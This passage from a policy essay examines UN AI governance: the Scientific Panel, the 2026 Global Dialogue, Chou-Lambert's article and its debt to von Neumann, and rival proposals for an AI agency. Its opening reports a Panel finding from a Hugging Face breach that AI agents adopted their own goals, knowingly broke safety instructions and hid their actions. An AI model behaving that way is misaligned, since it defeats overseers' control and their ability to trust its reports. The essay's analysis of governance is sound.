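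The members drew two lessons from the incident. The first was the ordinary one that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The second was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat uncertainty about it as reassuring.

The brief closely resembles the special reports on new risks that the Advisory Body proposed, and it came out within months of the incident. A right to company data would be most useful for this kind of event, since OpenAI and Hugging Face hold the most direct evidence of what happened.

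### The Panel's staff, including Chou-Lambert

Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat. In the preliminary report, Quintin Chou-Lambert is the first of three people from Gill's office listed under "Secretariat Coordination & Support". The list does not describe his duties, but it is more specific than his listing as a contact person for the Advisory Body project. Sebastian Frank, his fellow contact for the Digital Cooperation Fund, works on fundraising and logistics.

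The Panel's secretariat has less formal influence over the text than the Advisory Body's had. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, answering to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including two from the human rights office, whose absence from the Advisory Body's interim report Kaye had noted. The Panel's findings do not need UN approval. As with the Advisory Body, however, the published text does not show who drafted what.

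No public source shows that Chou-Lambert took part in negotiating the Compact or the August 2025 resolution, or in running the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue has a separate secretariat, which UNESCO and the ITU lead with support from Gill's office (Group of 77, 2026).

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and later appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. They spent about six months consulting before the first full meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions and showed that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

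Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of participants range from more than 3,000, in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, to more than 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The number of countries is more informative because, even if every absent country was one of the 118 that the Advisory Body had found outside all seven initiatives, well over 80 of the 118 attended. The Dialogue has therefore done much to narrow the representation gap, at least in attendance.

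The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's industry minister was among the featured attendees, and its ambassador in Geneva spoke about bridging divides in AI. China was also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and said it was more about optics than clear commitments.

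For many developing countries, the main issue was whether they would have any AI to govern. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned of dependence on foreign systems, some trained on developing countries' own data.

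López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access to it.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
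- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Few delegations would object to any of these, which limits how informative they are. The agreement on human rights also looks weaker in the countries' own statements. EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law, found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so a country can evidently support human rights language without being able to get its bloc to adopt it. All of these governments had accepted human rights as a topic for the Dialogue in August 2025, so leaving them out of a statement does not mean rejecting them.

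According to the post, universal access to AI was the one theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments. This seems right, although access is also the most expensive theme.

### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created in August 2025 and at work since March 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Created in August 2025, with one annual meeting instead of two |
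| AI standards exchange | Not part of the August 2025 resolution; compatibility of national rules is a topic for the Dialogue |
| Capacity development network | Not part of the resolution; governments encouraged UN agencies to help within their existing resources |
| Global fund for AI | In paragraph 63 of the Compact, governments asked for options for voluntary finance; the August 2025 resolution created no fund |
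| Global AI data framework | Not part of the resolution; a UN working group is discussing data governance more generally |
| AI office | In paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments asked for a proposal for an office that would build on the Envoy's office; the resulting office covers digital technology as a whole |

Governments acted most fully on the two proposals that needed little money and no new powers. The poorer countries that the fund was meant to help now have a regular meeting where they can ask for support, but the resolution provides no money for that support.

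### Talk without authority

Neither body can bind anyone. The Panel cannot prescribe policy, the Dialogue does not negotiate, and no company has to give either one information. In the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants found the Geneva meeting abstract and its path forward unclear. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

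The American complaint is almost the opposite, that the UN is trying to regulate a technology it should leave alone. There is little support for this in the August 2025 resolution, which gives neither body any power to regulate. A more plausible version of the complaint is that repeated discussion produces shared expectations that governments later turn into rules, which is roughly what supporters of the Dialogue hope will happen.

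Supporters answer the charge of powerlessness by arguing that governments will not accept common rules until they share some facts and have all had a say. When the Panel published its report, Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, but concedes that it also makes agreement harder. The G7 and the OECD can move faster, but most countries have no seat in either.

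This is a reasonable defence of the first year. Governments usually need time to trust new institutions with anything important, and they would probably not have approved a Panel with powers of inspection without a vote. But the defence is weaker if AI develops faster than the institutions do, and the Panel's own evidence dilemma suggests that it might. The Panel published its findings on the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, and the next Dialogue is not until May 2027. The Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly before then, but governments do not have to respond.

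Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", with annexes on subjects such as testing the most advanced models and sharing computing power. The roadmap would give the meetings a concrete result, but governments would have to negotiate it, and they designed the Dialogue to avoid negotiations.

The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more demanding task. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026, and they must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional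 forms of that governance.

Any common understandings will inform the review of the Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of both bodies. The Panel's members are appointed until February 2029, but the Dialogue has no fixed date or place after New York.

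## What Chou-Lambert has argued in public

Chou-Lambert argued publicly for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a 2025 article on international cooperation. The article, which has fewer than 450 words, appeared under the label "Future of AI 2025" on Business and Industry, a British website for business readers. He wrote that the UN was "set to establish" the two bodies that year, so he presumably finished the article before the General Assembly established them on 26 August.

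This short piece for a business website seems to be the only signed piece of his on AI governance that is easy to find, so it is a poor guide to his views as a whole. His World Economic Forum profile lists no publications or talks. He may well have spoken at conferences, as officials in similar posts often do, but no recording or transcript is readily available.

It is also a little unclear in what capacity he wrote the article. He signed it with his UN job title and did not say that the views were his own, but nothing suggests that the UN adopted it as a position. It is probably best read as an official's own explanation of work that his office supported, and so likely to be favourable.

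### The argument

Chou-Lambert starts with two ways AI could spread. In one, a few countries and companies go on developing most of it, much as happened with the internet, and get the scientific and economic gains first. In the other, AI becomes cheap and people everywhere use it to draft laws, diagnose diseases and help students. He thinks the second would spread the risks along with the benefits, and mentions bias, misleading diagnoses and "cognitive passivity", which presumably means letting a machine do one's thinking.

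He then points out that both could happen at once. This is the article's best point, and the Scientific Panel's later figures on widespread use and concentrated computing power fit it well.

Chou-Lambert next turns to disruption, as new industries appear and old ones automate. He cites an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that 40% of global employment is "exposed" to AI, "implying many winners and losers", but does not define "exposed". In the IMF's January 2024 analysis, a job is exposed if the abilities it requires overlap heavily with what AI can do. An exposed worker might lose the job, or might do it better and earn more, so the 40% is not a forecast of job losses or an estimate of how many people will win or lose.

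The IMF also estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries are exposed to AI. This slightly complicates the first scenario, because the countries most likely to gain from AI also have the largest share of jobs it could disrupt.

Chou-Lambert writes that companies and national governments can deal with many of these effects, but governments also need to cooperate because AI's data, uses and side effects cross borders. He favours small steps, such as the two UN bodies, over a grand plan because nobody knows when or how the changes will come. The two bodies would improve the evidence available to policymakers and help countries work together on governing AI. The UN would also look at ways to pay for capacity-building.

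Chou-Lambert moves rather quickly from AI's cross-border effects to the UN. If AI's effects cross borders, some cooperation would help, but it could happen in the G7, in the OECD or between Washington and Beijing. Chou-Lambert does not compare these options, which is understandable in so short an article, but much of the disagreement about AI governance is about where countries should cooperate.

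He also does not discuss autonomous weapons, engineered diseases or AI systems that escape human control, but this does not show what he thinks about them. He uses the word "survival" in the article only when reporting what someone else thought.

### What von Neumann meant

The idea of small steps comes from an essay that John von Neumann wrote for *Fortune* in 1955. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons and early computers and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to The Free Press, the magazine had asked prominent people to imagine America in 1980, and most were optimistic.

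In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had been tolerably safe because there was always more room to expand. Faster technology had mostly made operations larger rather than quicker, since human reaction times and habits set the pace. Companies, states and armies therefore covered more of the earth, and by 1955 the room was running out. Nuclear weapons were the obvious case, but he also expected people to start altering the climate within a few decades, which would tie countries' affairs together even more closely than the threat of war had.

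He considered two solutions and trusted neither. The first was to ban the dangerous technologies. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy worked for perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of that could exist only if international problems had already been solved. The second was to abolish war. He much preferred this, but the revulsion at war that followed the First World War had not survived the next serious crisis, and he saw no guarantee that the fear of nuclear war would survive one.

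Von Neumann concluded by elimination that the only option left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or perhaps from year to year. He did not explain how to recognise a correct decision. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, a forum post, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a man of unmatched intelligence was confessing that he had no answer. Alexander's suspicion has some merit, though it is slightly unfair because von Neumann had reasons for thinking that nothing better was available.

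Chou-Lambert quotes the phrase accurately and gives a fair account of how technology unsettles existing political arrangements, but he is more optimistic than von Neumann. He writes that von Neumann held that only such measures could "ensure human survival and flourishing". Von Neumann did not think anything could ensure survival. "The only safety possible is relative", he wrote, in a passage under the heading "Survival—a possibility".

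Their reasoning differs too. Chou-Lambert bases the small steps on uncertainty about the future. Von Neumann also stressed uncertainty, and warned that most early guesses about the political effects of new technology turn out wrong, but he relied more on the failure of the alternatives. Chou-Lambert's article does not explain what those alternatives were, or mention that the essay is seventy years old and mainly about nuclear energy, automation and the weather. The article's closing appeal to "human patience, flexibility and intelligence" also comes from von Neumann, whose essay ends on the same three qualities in the same order. Chou-Lambert names von Neumann twice earlier in the article but does not credit him for this appeal.

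Von Neumann was not against new institutions as such. He may seem an odd source of support for new UN bodies, since he advised against taking "presently proposed reforms too seriously", but he also thought it would be necessary to develop "suitable new political forms and procedures". Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, two years after the essay. The agency did not ban nuclear technology or abolish war, and it is hard to say whether von Neumann would have counted founding it as a small decision.

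### An agency for AI

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, want governments to build something comparable for AI. Both were involved in the Advisory Body, which decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency yet. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued that the present arrangements are no longer enough. The *Straits Times* published their article on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

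Their main reason is that AI is developing faster than governments can pass laws or regulators can hire staff, and they think building safeguards before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They add that national rules are diverging while the companies and the harms are international, that companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and that a few countries may take most of the benefits.

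The article's immediate target was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Four days earlier, he had proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI, built around a US-led forum, and had not mentioned the UN. Chesterman and Hall thought his proposal was better than every country improvising alone, but they did not want AI companies to set the terms.

Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and provide a trusted place to share information about the most advanced systems. It would not license every model. It could build on the existing international network of AI institutes, which already works on shared measurement and evaluation methods. Waiting for every country to agree would paralyze the effort, so a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil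 society groups and companies could start the work. Chesterman and Hall suggest middle powers such as the United Kingdom, India, Japan and the Gulf states. They regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run, but would not let either delay the start.

This proposal is closer to Chou-Lambert's position than the word "agency" suggests. A voluntary coalition that begins with measurement and standards is a fairly small step, and some of the agency's tasks overlap with what the Panel and the Dialogue already do. But Chesterman and Hall know what they want the steps to lead to, while Chou-Lambert does not mention an end goal or argue against an agency.

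It is less clear that the agency would solve the problems Chesterman and Hall list. They complain that companies resist meaningful constraints, but they describe no power for the agency to make a company hand over information or delay a release. A coalition without the United States would also have no direct authority over most of the leading developers. Its members might gain some leverage by setting conditions for access to their markets, but Chesterman and Hall do not develop this idea.

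### Many bodies instead of one

Others think a central agency is the wrong aim. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, called attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. Even developers do not fully understand how their models work, and the models can change after release. Countries' interests also diverge. Allies can cooperate closely, but a body that includes every country is limited to what all of them accept. Kerry and colleagues saw only limited opportunities for deep cooperation between the United States and China at the UN.

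They would therefore keep many overlapping forums and widen access to them, especially for poorer countries. Some forums would duplicate each other's work, but this would create natural experiments, and one forum's failure would not cause the others to fail. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organisations set its technical standards, with limited government involvement.

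Parallel efforts work well when one success is enough. If a single institute finds a good way to test models for dangerous abilities, everyone else can copy it. They work much less well when a single failure can harm everyone. If nine countries regulate carefully and a tenth allows the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, the nine are not much safer. Kerry and colleagues also concede that the internet's networks magnified the spread of harmful information and that its engineers had to add security and privacy later. The world could wait to fix those problems with the internet, but it may not always be able to wait with AI.

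Like the Brookings authors, Chou-Lambert prefers adaptable governance, but his examples put the UN at the centre, as Chesterman and Hall's article does. In practice the two camps overlap on testing. By August 2026 Tanner and colleagues, including Kerry, were reporting that participants in their discussion generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation of AI beyond what the AI safety institutes provide. Chesterman and Hall would give much the same work to the agency they propose.

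### Fast progress and permanent mistakes

A policy of small steps works if people find out about a mistake in time and can still undo it. Rapid progress makes it harder to find out in time. At the doubling rate that the Scientific Panel cited, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows three- to eightfold in a year, and the Dialogue meets once a year. Von Neumann's point that human reaction times set the pace also applies less well to AI agents, which can work through long tasks without waiting for anyone.

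But small steps can be faster than large ones, which are usually slow. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months, whereas governments would probably need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty for an agency with real powers. The need for speed is therefore partly an argument for small steps, and Chesterman and Hall in effect accept this when they propose to start without a universal treaty.

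Permanent mistakes are a harder problem for Chou-Lambert's argument. People usually favour small steps because each one is easy to correct, but von Neumann asked for decisions that are correct in the first place. If each decision carried an independent 1% chance of irreversible disaster, to use an invented figure, the chance of getting through a hundred of them would be about 37%. Dividing a policy into small decisions therefore does not help unless it also makes the errors smaller or easier to undo. With AI, it may do neither for some errors. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall every copy.

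Small steps are probably adequate for most of the risks Chou-Lambert names. A hospital can stop using a tool that gives misleading diagnoses, and a government can change a training programme that fails. For irreversible harms, governments would do better to agree in advance on what evidence should lead to what response. Working out how to measure the Advisory Body's three triggers for an agency would be a small decision in von Neumann's sense, and it would make a large one quicker if necessary.

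Calls for larger steps became more common in the autumn of 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. The same month, AFP reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) that a candidate to lead the UN wanted governments to regulate AI much as they do nuclear weapons.

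Guterres also went further than Chou-Lambert's article. On 24 November he told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with independent oversight, and to hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. Guterres was setting out an official position as head of the UN, more than a year after Chou-Lambert, a member of his staff, wrote a short article for a business website. The available sources don't show Chou-Lambert publicly endorsing or opposing these proposals.
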